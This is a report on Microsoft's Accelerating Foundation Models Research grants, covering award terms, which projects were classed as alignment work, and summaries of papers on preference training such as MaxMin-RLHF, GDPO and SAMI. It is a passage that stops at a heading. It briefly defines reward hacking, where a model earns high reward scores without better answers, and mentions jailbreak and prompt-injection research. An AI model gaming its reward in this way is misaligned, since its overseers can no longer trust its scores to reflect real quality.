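# Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research awards for aligning AI with human goals and values

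## What was the program, and what did an award give a research team?

Accelerating Foundation Models Research (AFMR) was a Microsoft Research grant program. Starting in 2023, it gave university teams access to large AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and credits to pay for using them. The models included GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The first of AFMR's three goals was to align AI with shared human goals, values and preferences. Microsoft has since closed the program and keeps its web pages as an archive.

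A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be used for nearly any task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

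### Why Microsoft opened the models to universities

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Evelyne Viegas, a senior director at Microsoft Research who became the public face of AFMR, was excited at first. She then worried that researchers outside industry might not be able to use the technology and that academic work would fall behind as a result, she recalled in *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*, the Microsoft Research post that introduced the program. According to Microsoft's *AI 'for all'*, a feature on the program, academics often have to queue for shared computers that may lack the power to run a large model. Universities could not run GPT-4 on their own hardware at all, because OpenAI did not release it for download.

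Microsoft had already run a smaller program of this kind, the Microsoft Turing Academic Program, which let a few academics work with the company's own Turing language model. Viegas described it in a Microsoft Research podcast episode, *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2025). One motive was safety. Microsoft wanted outsiders to examine the model because, she said, "we cannot just drink our own Kool-Aid". But the company could not extend the arrangement to many universities without a platform that handled security, privacy and confidentiality. Azure, which by 2023 also hosted OpenAI's models, provided that platform.

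Microsoft dates AFMR's launch to April 2023. The program began as a pilot with a small number of participants, and Microsoft Research described four of their projects. A team at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) built a chatbot to help students revise essays in English. Stanford researchers adapted language models to summarize radiology reports, a team at North Carolina A&T State University worked on traffic monitoring with drone data, and Harvard astronomers built a chat application based on astronomy papers. None of the four projects was mainly about making a model's behavior match human values, although that was the program's first goal.

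### What Microsoft meant by alignment

The first goal on the program's main page, Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, was to "align AI with shared human goals, values, and preferences via research on models". The page linked this research to safety, robustness, sustainability, responsibility and transparency, and to new evaluation methods for measuring rapid progress. The second goal was to improve human interactions through sociotechnical research (work on how people and institutions use the technology), and the third was to speed up discovery in the natural sciences.

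This definition is wider than the one AI researchers more often use, which is getting a model to do what its developers or users intend. The questions Microsoft suggested to applicants included how to evaluate foundation models, how to reduce bias, manipulation and misinformation, how to let models keep learning from human feedback, and how to keep their outputs faithful to real-world evidence. Only the question about human feedback comes close to RLHF. A team that tested whether a model's summaries agree with experimental findings could call its work alignment under this heading, so a count of AFMR's alignment projects will be higher than one based on the narrower meaning.

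### The fall 2023 call

Microsoft Research opened a worldwide call for proposals for *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* on August 24, 2023. Applicants had less than three weeks, until September 12, and Microsoft planned to notify the winners on September 22. The research period ran from September 2023 to January 2024. Microsoft Research received close to 400 proposals from 170 universities in 33 countries. Microsoft later said the whole grant program included 200 projects.

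A selected team could receive up to $20,000 in Azure credits, which expired on January 31, 2024, a little over four months after the planned notification date. This was prepaid use of Microsoft's services and could not pay a salary. On the OpenAI side, the call offered:

- GPT-4, by prompting only
- the older GPT-3 models, by prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a team's own examples)
- Codex, for computer code
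- embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings
- DALL-E 2, for images

Teams could also use open-source models, including Meta's Llama-2 family, and Azure's speech, vision and translation services. Microsoft also invited participants to conferences and virtual events and gave them the chance to work with its own scientists. Viegas argued that seeing other teams' work speeds up research in a way that access to resources alone cannot.

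Microsoft Research's *How to apply* sets out the rules. The principal investigator, who leads the project, had to be a full-time faculty member at a degree-granting college or university. The work had to be non-commercial and fit the approved uses of the Azure OpenAI service. Proposals were one or two pages long. Microsoft could publicize their content along with the applicant's name, and owed applicants no confidentiality. Winners also had to accept Azure's general terms and the Azure OpenAI code of conduct. This last condition may have constrained safety research, since a team that wanted to provoke a model into harmful output had to make the experiment comply with rules written for customers.

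Microsoft chose the winners internally, at its sole discretion, and gave unsuccessful applicants no feedback. A public funder would normally send proposals to outside reviewers and publish its criteria. Outsiders cannot tell why Microsoft supported one evaluation project and not another, or whether projects likely to embarrass the models' owners were less likely to be chosen, though there is no evidence that they were. The listed conditions gave Microsoft no right to approve papers before publication.

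### The track for minority-serving institutions

In the podcast, Viegas admitted that the first open call drew "really no participation" from minority-serving institutions, which Microsoft had promised to include. These are US colleges and universities that enroll large shares of students from minority groups, among them historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions. Many of their researchers had not heard of the program or did not think they could apply. Some also had heavy teaching loads, which credits could not reduce.

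Microsoft therefore ran a second call that included cash. *Innovation + Society* (2024), a slide deck from the company's team on technology and fundamental rights, lists the terms as $20,000 in Azure credits plus $50,000 in unrestricted funding. Viegas explained that the extra support was meant to give students time for the projects. Two-page proposals were due on November 30, 2023, the research ran from January to June 2024, and the teams were to present their work at Microsoft's headquarters later that year.

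Microsoft Research's *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* (2024) named the first ten recipients on January 30, 2024.

| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesar Torres | University of Texas at Arlington | Creative decisions in creative practices | Creativity and Design |
| Nikita Soni | University of Illinois Chicago | Visual storytelling tools for children | Creativity and Design |
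| Muhammed Idris | Morehouse School of Medicine | Culturally congruent communication about cancer | Cognition and Societal Benefits |
| Hajar Homayouni | San Diego State University | Synthetic medical data that protects privacy | Cognition and Societal Benefits |
| Junzhou Huang | University of Texas at Arlington | Survival prediction from pathology images and text | Cognition and Societal Benefits |
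| Pedram Rooshenas | University of Illinois Chicago | Teaching assistant for computer science courses | Cognition and Societal Benefits |
| Kinnis Gosha | Morehouse College | AI systems that evaluate workforce performance | Benchmarks, Evaluation and Measurement |
| Davi Valerio de Queiroz Rodrigues | University of Texas at El Paso | Natural language and wireless sensing | Model Advancement |
| Amr Magdy | University of California, Riverside | Cameras that interpret their own images | Multimodal and Crossmodal Learning |
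| Xiang (Susie) Zhao | Alabama A&M University | Environmental justice in disaster recovery and city planning | Responsible AI |

Microsoft's headings are at best a rough guide to who was working on alignment. The last four projects are in the four focus areas under the alignment goal, but none of their titles mentions human values or preferences. Idris's project is outside those areas, yet it comes closer to the idea of alignment than any of the four. He said in the podcast that his team wanted models that match the values, beliefs and communication styles of the communities they serve.

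The announcement gave no sums for individual recipients, but NNPA's *Zhao will use $50,000 grant for collaborative AI research* confirms that Zhao received the $50,000 as well as credits. If all ten received the advertised amounts, the track cost Microsoft $500,000 in cash and $200,000 in credits. For the much larger general program, Microsoft advertised only the $20,000 ceiling, which does not show how much any given team received or used.

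### The link to the White House

In the same announcement, Microsoft Research called AFMR part of Microsoft's pledge to support President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But Biden signed that order in October 2023, half a year after AFMR began, and the word "pledge" links to a Microsoft post of July 21, 2023. That post appears to be *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, which concerns an earlier set of voluntary commitments that the White House had drafted for AI companies, plus some that Microsoft added.

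Microsoft (2023) published the full list of promises that week, and the eleventh is the one about AFMR. The company promised to invest more in its academic programs so that outside researchers could use its foundation models and the Azure OpenAI Service "to undertake research and validate findings". It described this as an expansion of AFMR and the Turing program, and mentioned researchers at minority-serving institutions. The pilot was already running by then, so the commitment can only have shaped the later open call and minority-serving track.

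Microsoft made a separate pledge tied to the order itself. In *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), it promised $20 million in Azure credits to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US government effort to give researchers computing power. It also cited AFMR as an example of its earlier support for academics. The $20 million would cover a thousand AFMR awards at the maximum of $20,000 each.

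### The end of the program and its successor

Microsoft gave no closing date for AFMR. In March 2025 Viegas still described it in the podcast as an evolving program. On December 4, 2025, Microsoft Research published *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* (2025), the page of a successor initiative known as AARI, which refers to the groundwork AFMR had laid. AFMR's own page, Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2023), already pointed to the successor in the version last modified on December 15, 2025, but that version had no closing notice. The archived page now opens with one, so the notice seems to have been added after mid-December 2025, though awards may well have stopped earlier.

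AARI supports research on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Its goals are useful applications, a better understanding of how agents work, and safety and responsibility. Microsoft Research lists twelve projects, far fewer than AFMR had, and pairs every university lead with a named Microsoft researcher. Ten of the twelve universities are also listed as AFMR collaborators. Four projects have titles that refer to safety, risk or security, including one at Stanford on the risks that emerge when several agents work together and one at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur on provably safe methods for reasoning models. Others deal with robots, supply chains and visual memory. Microsoft Research's page does not state what an award is worth.

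### What a team can and cannot do with hosted access

AFMR offered most of its OpenAI models through hosted access, in which a team sends an input over the internet and receives an output. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, stay on the provider's servers.

Much research needs only access to a model. The KAIST team gave its GPT-4 chatbot to 213 students for a semester and then, Microsoft reported, analyzed their questions and essay revisions. With access to several models, a team can compare them. Idris's group at Morehouse compared general-purpose models such as ChatGPT with medically tuned ones and found, he said in the podcast, that the general models wrote more understandable health information while the medical models were safer and more accurate. A team can also have a strong model write synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for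 training or testing another model, or grade other models' answers, which costs much less than using human graders.

Without a model's weights, researchers cannot trace which internal computations led to an answer or try out a new training method on the model. Under the fall 2023 terms, a team could not run RLHF on GPT-4 at all. GPT-3 was a partial exception, because a team could change its behavior by fine-tuning it on examples they supplied, but the changed weights stayed on Azure.

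Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this kind of access is not enough to judge whether a system is safe. An auditor who can only send queries must look for failures largely by trial and error. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to break the model, look for the internal causes of a failure, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. They also wanted auditors to see documentation of how the developer trained and tested the system. Their argument is about audits, but it applies strongly to any paper that concludes from good benchmark answers that a model is safe, and less to a study that only describes how a model answers a set of questions.

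The AFMR awards did not confine teams to closed models. The call included Llama-2, whose weights Meta had made public, and Viegas said in the podcast that the program later added Phi, Microsoft's own family of smaller models. Idris's team worked with open-source models alongside the GPT series. With an open model, a team can inspect and change the weights and test a new form of preference training from start to finish. But the findings apply first to that model, and in 2023 Llama-2 was considerably weaker than GPT-4. Only OpenAI, or someone with its permission, could determine whether the same method would work on GPT-4.

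## Which universities and projects were listed under the alignment goal?

Microsoft sorted AFMR's projects into nine focus areas and put four of them under the alignment goal. Each area has a web page that gives the university, principal investigator (PI) and a short description for every project, and "related papers" for some. *AFMR: Model Advancement* (2024) lists 42 projects, *AFMR: Benchmarks, Evaluation and Measurement* (2024) lists 39, and *AFMR: Multimodal and Crossmodal Learning* (2024) lists 14. The page for the fourth area, Responsible AI, lists at least 11. The total is at least 106, more than half of the 200 projects Microsoft reported for AFMR.

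| Focus area | Projects | Projects with no paper | Typical subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Advancement | 42 | 19 | Reasoning, factual accuracy, use of tools, cheaper models | Robert West, EPFL in Lausanne: cooperation among AI agents. Hanna Hajishirzi, University of Washington: models that look up documents before answering |
| Benchmarks, Evaluation and Measurement | 39 | 18 | Tests of reasoning, cultural knowledge and trustworthiness | Ion Stoica, Berkeley: models as judges of other models' answers. Lichao Sun, Lehigh University: a test of trustworthiness in eight parts |
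| Multimodal and Crossmodal Learning | 14 | 4 | Images, video, sound and location data | Yong Jae Lee, University of Wisconsin-Madison: models that handle pictures and text. Cyrus Shahabi, University of Southern California: prediction of people's movements |
| Responsible AI | 11 | 4 | Attacks on models, misinformation, bias | Somak Aditya, IIT Kharagpur: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Kai Shu, Illinois Institute of Technology: factual errors and misinformation |

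Most of the descriptions summarize proposals, so they show what a team planned, not necessarily what it did. The description of Aditya Vashistha's project at Cornell still contains a request for $30,000 in Azure credits, more than the fall 2023 call allowed.

The pages name 101 PIs at 67 institutions. Five PIs appear twice, and one of those repeats looks like a mistake. Under Model Advancement, Microsoft credits Amr Magdy of the University of California, Riverside with a project that turns radar signals into written summaries. But Microsoft's announcement of the grants for minority-serving institutions lists Magdy with the project on cameras and Davi Valerio de Queiroz Rodrigues of the University of Texas at El Paso with the one on wireless sensing. Rodrigues is missing from all four pages. Microsoft seems to have entered the wrong name, in which case the correct totals are 102 PIs and 68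 institutions.

### Where the teams were

American universities ran 81 of the 106 projects. Stanford had nine, Berkeley and the University of Washington had five each, and Carnegie Mellon had four, together more than a fifth of the total. Stanford's projects had little in common. For example, Michael Frank wanted models to learn language from less data, closer to the way children do, while Tengyu Ma wanted them to prove theorems. Without knowing how many proposals each university submitted, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the selection favored these universities or they applied more often.

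The other 25 projects were in 11 countries. India had six, Canada five, the United Kingdom four and South Korea three. Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had one each. None was in Africa, Latin America or China, although the fall 2023 call had drawn proposals from 33 countries.

This is a narrow base for a goal about shared human values, and the projects on culture make it look narrower. Six projects examined whether models understand or favor particular cultures. Five were at American universities, and the sixth, Monojit Choudhury's, was at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. Vashistha's team at Cornell planned to test what models know about Indian customs and artifacts, while the six projects in India were about reasoning, mathematical proof, databases, causal inference, automatic evaluation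 and jailbreaks. Other cultural research may have come from a wider range of countries, since the program's second goal had a separate focus area, described in Microsoft's *Multicultural Analysis and Empowerment*.

### How close the projects came to human values

Nine of the 106 descriptions focus mainly on people's preferences, values or moral judgments. The count is partly subjective, and a more generous reader might add three or four.

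Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford proposed to study RLHF with simulated feedback, in which a language model replaces the human raters and chooses between answers. This costs less than using human raters and is easier to repeat. Microsoft's one-sentence description of the project covers whether simulated feedback is useful at all, along with two known weaknesses of RLHF, reward hacking and distribution shift. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn high scores from the reward model without giving better answers. Distribution shift occurs when a system receives inputs unlike those in its training data.

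Sanmi Koyejo, also at Stanford, argued that ordinary human feedback conveys very little of what raters think when they can only mark one answer as better than another. His team planned to have GPT-3 and GPT-4 produce samples for comparison. A further layer of human evaluators would then assess how far the outputs agreed and explain their assessment in ordinary language. The team would judge the method by how often people agreed and how well their assessments predicted results. It also hoped to learn where human and model oversight differ.

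James Evans at the University of Chicago wanted to use simulated public opinion as a check on AI systems. Before an automated task starts, a language model would simulate the reactions of many kinds of people in a local, national or global population. If a large part of the relevant public would find the action unacceptable, the system would stop. This is the most ambitious of the nine proposals, and it depends on the claim in the first sentence of Microsoft's published description that language models can accurately reproduce the beliefs and attitudes of different parts of the public.

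Other evidence on Microsoft's pages counts against that premise. Varun Chandrasekaran's project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign cites Santurkar and colleagues, who found that one of OpenAI's models tended to express only the dominant viewpoint of certain groups. A guardrail built on such a model could approve an action that a minority would strongly oppose, because the simulated minority would express the same views as everyone else. Evans's idea might still work with better models or prompts, but the team would have to show that before anyone relied on the check.

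Mengye Ren at New York University asked what happens to a model's values after people customize it. A company may train a model to avoid toxic or biased answers, and a user may then fine-tune it repeatedly on personal data. Ren's team suspected that this could undo the earlier training. They proposed a safety review after each round of customization and several ways to sequence the two steps.

The other five of the nine projects are less specific. Yiming Yang at Carnegie Mellon planned a universal reward model to guide other models. Carlee Joe-Wong, also at Carnegie Mellon, wanted to combine several language models, using human feedback to choose which to call within a budget. Chuang Gan at the University of Massachusetts Amherst proposed aligning models using principles, with less need for human annotation. Sarath Chandar at Polytechnique Montréal wanted models to adapt to people's changing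 preferences without wasteful retraining. Tobias Gerstenberg at Stanford planned to make models' moral and social reasoning more like that of humans.

The six cultural projects are nearly as relevant to alignment, because a model that treats one society's customs as the default will serve people elsewhere badly, even if it follows instructions well. Tanushree Mitra at the University of Washington planned to audit models in hiring and loan review, with particular attention to the Global South. Her colleague Yulia Tsvetkov proposed anthropology-based tests of cultural bias.

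A much larger group worked on reliability and security. Neil Gong at Duke studied prompt injection, in which someone tampers with a model's input so that the model does its task wrongly or does a different one. Steven Euijong Whang at KAIST worked on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Jose Hernandez-Orallo at the Universitat Politècnica de València wanted to predict whether a model's answer to each question would be valid, partly by using small models to forecast the failures of large ones. These projects deal with faults that nearly everyone would want fixed, so they don't have to settle whose values a model should follow.

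Shared techniques can mislead here. Ma's project on theorem proving would have used RLHF, but its purpose was better mathematics.

Some projects have no visible connection to human values. Amir Gholami at Berkeley worked on making models run faster and use less memory. Laura Gagliardi at the University of Chicago wanted language models to help set up quantum chemistry simulations by choosing which part of a molecule's electronic structure to calculate in detail. Leila Hashemi-Beni at North Carolina A&T State University was building the traffic-monitoring system from AFMR's pilot phase. Even the Responsible AI page lists a project by Tao Wang at the University of North Texas on how wireless networks allocate resources.

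### Whether "alignment" is a fair name for all this

There is a reasonable argument for Microsoft's broad heading. Microsoft Research describes Model Advancement as work on alignment, robustness, interpretability, reasoning and interaction together, and in practice these are hard to separate. Developers need to measure a model's behavior to know whether training has brought it closer to what people want. A model that invents its sources will fail its users even if it is aligned with their values. The goal also mentions sustainability, so Gholami's work on more efficient computing fits its wording.

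The broad heading may also have allowed useful changes of direction. Junjie Hu's project at Wisconsin-Madison was about grounding a model's reasoning in evidence, but both papers listed under it are about training or editing models to behave in preferred ways. Furong Huang at the University of Maryland proposed models for making sequences of decisions, and her list includes *MaxMin-RLHF*, which is about people whose preferences differ. A funder that accepted only proposals with "values" in the title might have rejected both.

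The argument against the alignment heading is that it leaves almost nothing out. Faster and better-reasoning models are more useful to whoever directs them, whatever their aims, so this progress can occur whether alignment improves or worsens. The goals also overlap: Microsoft listed cultural research under the first goal when it classed the work as evaluation and under the second when it classed it as multicultural analysis. Gagliardi's chemistry would fit the third goal, scientific discovery in the natural sciences, far better than the first.

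The objection is the stronger argument if someone uses the total to measure effort. The figure of 106 alignment projects is accurate by Microsoft's definition, but if alignment covers only human preferences, values and moral judgment, the number is about nine, or 15 with the cultural projects.

### What the paper lists are worth

About 45 of the 106 projects have no related paper. The share is higher among the nine projects closest to human values, which matter most for the program's first goal. Six of them have none, including those of Hashimoto, Koyejo and Evans, but nine projects are too few to support a theory about why. Microsoft had time to add papers, since the web data for the three largest pages show edits in August 2025, more than a year and a half after the credits from the fall 2023 call expired.

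Adrian Weller's project at Cambridge has no paper listed, but Microsoft reports findings from it, including that language models can outperform common machine-learning methods at modeling real-world functions when data are scarce or background knowledge is important.

A full list is not much better as evidence, because "related paper" is a loose term and Microsoft applied it carelessly:

- Alan Ritter's project at Georgia Tech was about extracting data from tables in scientific articles. One of its six papers, *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, dates from October 2021, a year and a half before AFMR began.
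- Song Han's project at MIT was about compressing models so that they need less memory. The only paper under it concerns bias in software that removes patients' names from clinical records.
- One "paper" under Qingyun Wu's evaluation project at Pennsylvania State University is an online course.
- Cihang Xie's list at the University of California, Santa Cruz has a benchmark called AQA-Bench twice, and a study of jailbreaking twice under slightly different titles.

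*ReConcile*, a paper on getting several models to discuss a problem until they agree, appears under two PIs. Pawan Goyal's project at IIT Kharagpur was about automatic evaluation of text, while Mohit Bansal's list at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has other papers on cooperation between models. The entry under Goyal is probably an error, though a paper can also be listed twice because two teams wrote it together. Joint work would explain why the same study of covert harms in AI-written conversations is under both Choudhury and Mitra, whose projects were both about culture.

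A long list of related papers can also overstate what AFMR supported. Huang's list has at least 19 papers, on subjects that range from robot learning to image watermarks. At least six of them came out between April and early September 2023, before Microsoft planned to notify the winners of the fall call. The program could have supported some of those six if Huang was in the pilot, but Microsoft does not say which round each project was in. The list looks like a busy laboratory's general output over about a year, so counting the related papers would credit AFMR with work that the laboratory would have done anyway.

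### Looking for the program in the acknowledgments

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. An acknowledgment of AFMR there is better evidence that the program helped than a listing on Microsoft's web pages, because it comes from the people who did the work. However, authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and an acknowledgment seldom shows how much the support mattered.

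Seven papers show how the test works. They are not a random sample, and some are easy to find only because they name the program, so they cannot show what share of the listed papers would pass.

Microsoft lists one of the seven papers, *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (2024), under Anthony Cohn's project on logical reasoning at the University of Leeds. The paper acknowledges Azure credits that Microsoft provided through AFMR to "AGC", Cohn's initials. It also acknowledges British research councils, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Cohere, which gave further computing credits.

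The missing output of Hashimoto's project could be among three papers from his group. *AlpacaFarm*, which presents a way of simulating human feedback, is very close to the project in subject. It credits two Stanford centers, Stability AI and several other funders, but not Microsoft. It came out in May 2023, only a month after AFMR's launch, so the proposal may have grown out of it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, on automatic grading of models, came out in April 2024, when an AFMR award could have contributed. It thanks OpenAI and Together AI for credits to run models, so the team could use OpenAI's models without Azure. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) names Stanford, Amazon, Google and the US National Science Foundation among Hashimoto's supporters, but not Microsoft. He may have used the award for something else, or hardly used it. It remains unclear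 whether any paper by Koyejo or Evans credits the program.

The other three papers name AFMR but are missing from the three longest lists. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collects people's feedback on their conversations with language models, so it fits the alignment goal better than most of what Microsoft listed. Part of the team was at Oxford, which has no project on any of the four pages, though Microsoft may have filed the award under another goal. The team's main grant came from Meta. The team describes Microsoft's contribution as additional computing support and also thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for access or credits.

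*YourBench* (2025), a paper on building custom tests for models, acknowledges AFMR for hosted models and credits. It also acknowledges a similar program at Anthropic and a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) acknowledges funding from AFMR, the regional government of Valencia, and a research chair at the Universitat Politècnica de València. That is Hernandez-Orallo's university, and his project was about predicting when models fail. Microsoft lists no paper under the project, but this one very probably belongs there. If so, at least one of the 45 or so empty entries is due to Microsoft's record-keeping rather than a lack of results.

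## What did the teams publish about training models to follow human preferences and values?

Microsoft's Model Advancement page lists several related papers about human preferences and values. Five of them come from four projects, led by Furong Huang at Maryland, Junjie Hu at Wisconsin-Madison, Thomas Griffiths at Princeton and Tobias Gerstenberg at Stanford. Of the four, only Gerstenberg's project, which produced two of the papers, was among the nine projects that set out to study preferences, values or moral judgment.

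### Protecting the worst-off group

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to all raters' choices, as if they all wanted the same thing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that when groups of raters have different preferences, the reward model learns an average of those preferences, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. They also proved that the trained model must fall short of the best model for a given group by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the ratings shrinks. A gap remains even with unlimited ratings in the same proportions.

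Their alternative comes from an egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The rule is to make the worst-off as well off as possible. For a language model, the objective becomes:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\min_{u} F_u(\pi)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here π is the model being trained, and F_u is the average reward that group u's own reward model gives π's answers. KL measures how much π differs from the original model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

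In a hypothetical example, group A is 80% of users and group B is 20%. Training could produce either of two versions of the model, called policies, which differ from the original by the same amount.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average over all users | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

Averaging selects policy 1, and max-min selects policy 2. Among 100 users, choosing policy 2 over policy 1 lowers group A's total reward by 32 points and raises group B's by 10. Max-min would make the same choice even if group B were one user in a hundred, so a very small group can outweigh everyone else.

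Developers rarely know which group a rater belongs to, so the method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. After that, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward.

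The team first tested this by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the data, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With one reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Max-min made the reviews both positive and short, though this was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible.

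A second test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 standing in for human raters. When majority users outnumbered minority users ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is below chance. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. In one of three datasets, max-min won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's, against 55% and 45% for RLHF with the single reward model. With only fifty prompts, chance alone could move any one of these figures by about seven points. But the minority did better under max-min in all three datasets, which is less likely to be due to chance.

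The objective also assumes that different groups' rewards are comparable. A reward model of this kind predicts choices from the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for group B would not change the model's predictions, but group B might no longer count as the worst off, so someone has to choose a zero point for each group's rewards.

The acknowledgements name the US National Science Foundation, defense research agencies and several companies, but neither Microsoft nor AFMR. Later researchers have mainly tried to improve on the method. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the method performs significantly worse when the data are unbalanced, which is the situation it was meant for. Its alternative learns traits that the groups share, so the minority's reward model doesn't depend only on the minority's few ratings. This alternative did better in almost all the experiments.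 *MPO* (2025) also points to practical limitations and proposes mixing preferences by post-processing.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that standard RLHF, which uses one reward model, frequently produces rankings that go against majority preferences. The proof shows that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.

### Reproducing a group's spread of opinion

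Max-min looks for one way of answering that is acceptable to every group. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead wanted a model whose answers vary as a population's do. If 56% of people hold one view and 8% hold another, the model should express those views about 56% and 8% of the time.

The team started with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method related to RLHF that needs less computation. It trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. If some people prefer answer 1 and others prefer answer 2, their pairs push the model in opposite directions and partly cancel out, so the model learns the larger group's preference. The team found that during DPO training, the model increasingly favored the majority's preferred answers over the rejected ones, but it ranked the minority's pairs in the wrong order and got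 steadily worse at them.

Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) avoids the clash by having the model first state a belief, such as "very bad job", and then write a response that expresses it. One part of the training matches the model's probabilities for the beliefs to their actual distribution in the group. The other applies DPO separately under each belief, so a critic's preferences no longer cancel a supporter's. *A-IPO* (2025) points out that GDPO reduces to ordinary DPO when there is only one belief.

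For the main experiment, the team used GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions on global issues, with answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, into dialogues. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). Supervised fine-tuning on example answers came before DPO and GDPO. The table gives the average distance between the beliefs in Pythia's answers and those of each country, where 0 is a perfect match.

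| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made the match much worse, while GDPO improved it. GPT-4o did worst, at 0.53 to 0.55, but it was given only five examples in its prompt, so this result is weak evidence of how it would do after training. GDPO also had the smallest distance when the team trained the models to write Amazon film reviews with a realistic spread of ratings.

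The second step worked less well. As graded by GPT-4o, Pythia's response contained the belief it had just generated in only 57% to 59% of cases. With DPO, the figure was 39% to 47%. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group and data in which people's beliefs are explicit.

The two methods treat minorities very differently. If 8% of users hold a view, GDPO expresses it in 8% of answers, so those users will still see other views 92% of the time. That suits a simulated opinion survey but is a poor fit for a personal assistant, where max-min or a model adapted to the individual would serve those users better.

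Yao and colleagues thank AFMR by its full name, along with NVIDIA, the National Science Foundation and two Wisconsin funders. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) later pursued the same target with less data, using a method that needs no training on opinion distributions. On the same set of survey questions and a second set about health, the method came 8% to 26% closer to people's real answers than an earlier method, Modular Pluralism.

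### Following written principles without human ratings

Gerstenberg's group at Stanford tried to train models without human ratings. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that a model trained only on ordinary text already weakly links a principle to the behavior it describes. Their method, SAMI, strengthens that link.

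First, a language model writes principles and their opposites, for example "be concise" and "be long-winded". The program combines these into short lists called constitutions. The model in training then answers the same question under two different constitutions, and the program calculates how probable each answer is under each of them. Training requires no human judgments about which answer is better. It raises the probability of each answer under the constitution it was written under, compared with the other one. This increases the mutual information between constitutions and answers, meaning how much can be inferred about one from the other.

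The team tried the method on Mistral-7B, an open model, with principles written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged which answers fitted the principles. After three rounds, the trained model beat the original on 66% of questions that called for helpfulness and 77% of those that called for harmlessness. It also narrowly beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, with win rates of about 55% and 57%. The final model was trained on only 768 examples, which supports the idea that the training draws out something already in the model.

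Results were mixed on summaries of Reddit posts. Mistral-7B improved on its original version but lost slightly to the instruction-tuned version, while the larger Mixtral-8x7B beat that version 65% of the time. Principles written by a weak model worked about as well as those written by Claude. When it reasoned before writing, Llama-3-70B, the largest model in the study, beat its original version 67% of the time on principles that were not used in training, such as unusual summary styles.

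SAMI teaches a model to follow principles, including harmful ones. The constitutions included harmful principles as contrasts, and Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the method to train a model to follow them. Good principles can also lead to poor answers. For example, when asked how to pick a lock, the trained model replied that this was illegal in most jurisdictions and recommended a locksmith, which doesn't help a hobbyist who owns the lock. Training for too long makes the model produce gibberish, and the method tends to favor longer answers.

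The May 2024 preprint has no acknowledgements, so it doesn't show whether AFMR supported the work. A follow-up, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), found that SAMI beat DPO at following set principles across a wider range of tasks. *ENIGMA* (2025) builds SAMI's comparison into reinforcement learning. A direct version made each training step about ten times slower, but a redesigned one added at most about 20% to the time per step.

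### Asking the user what they want

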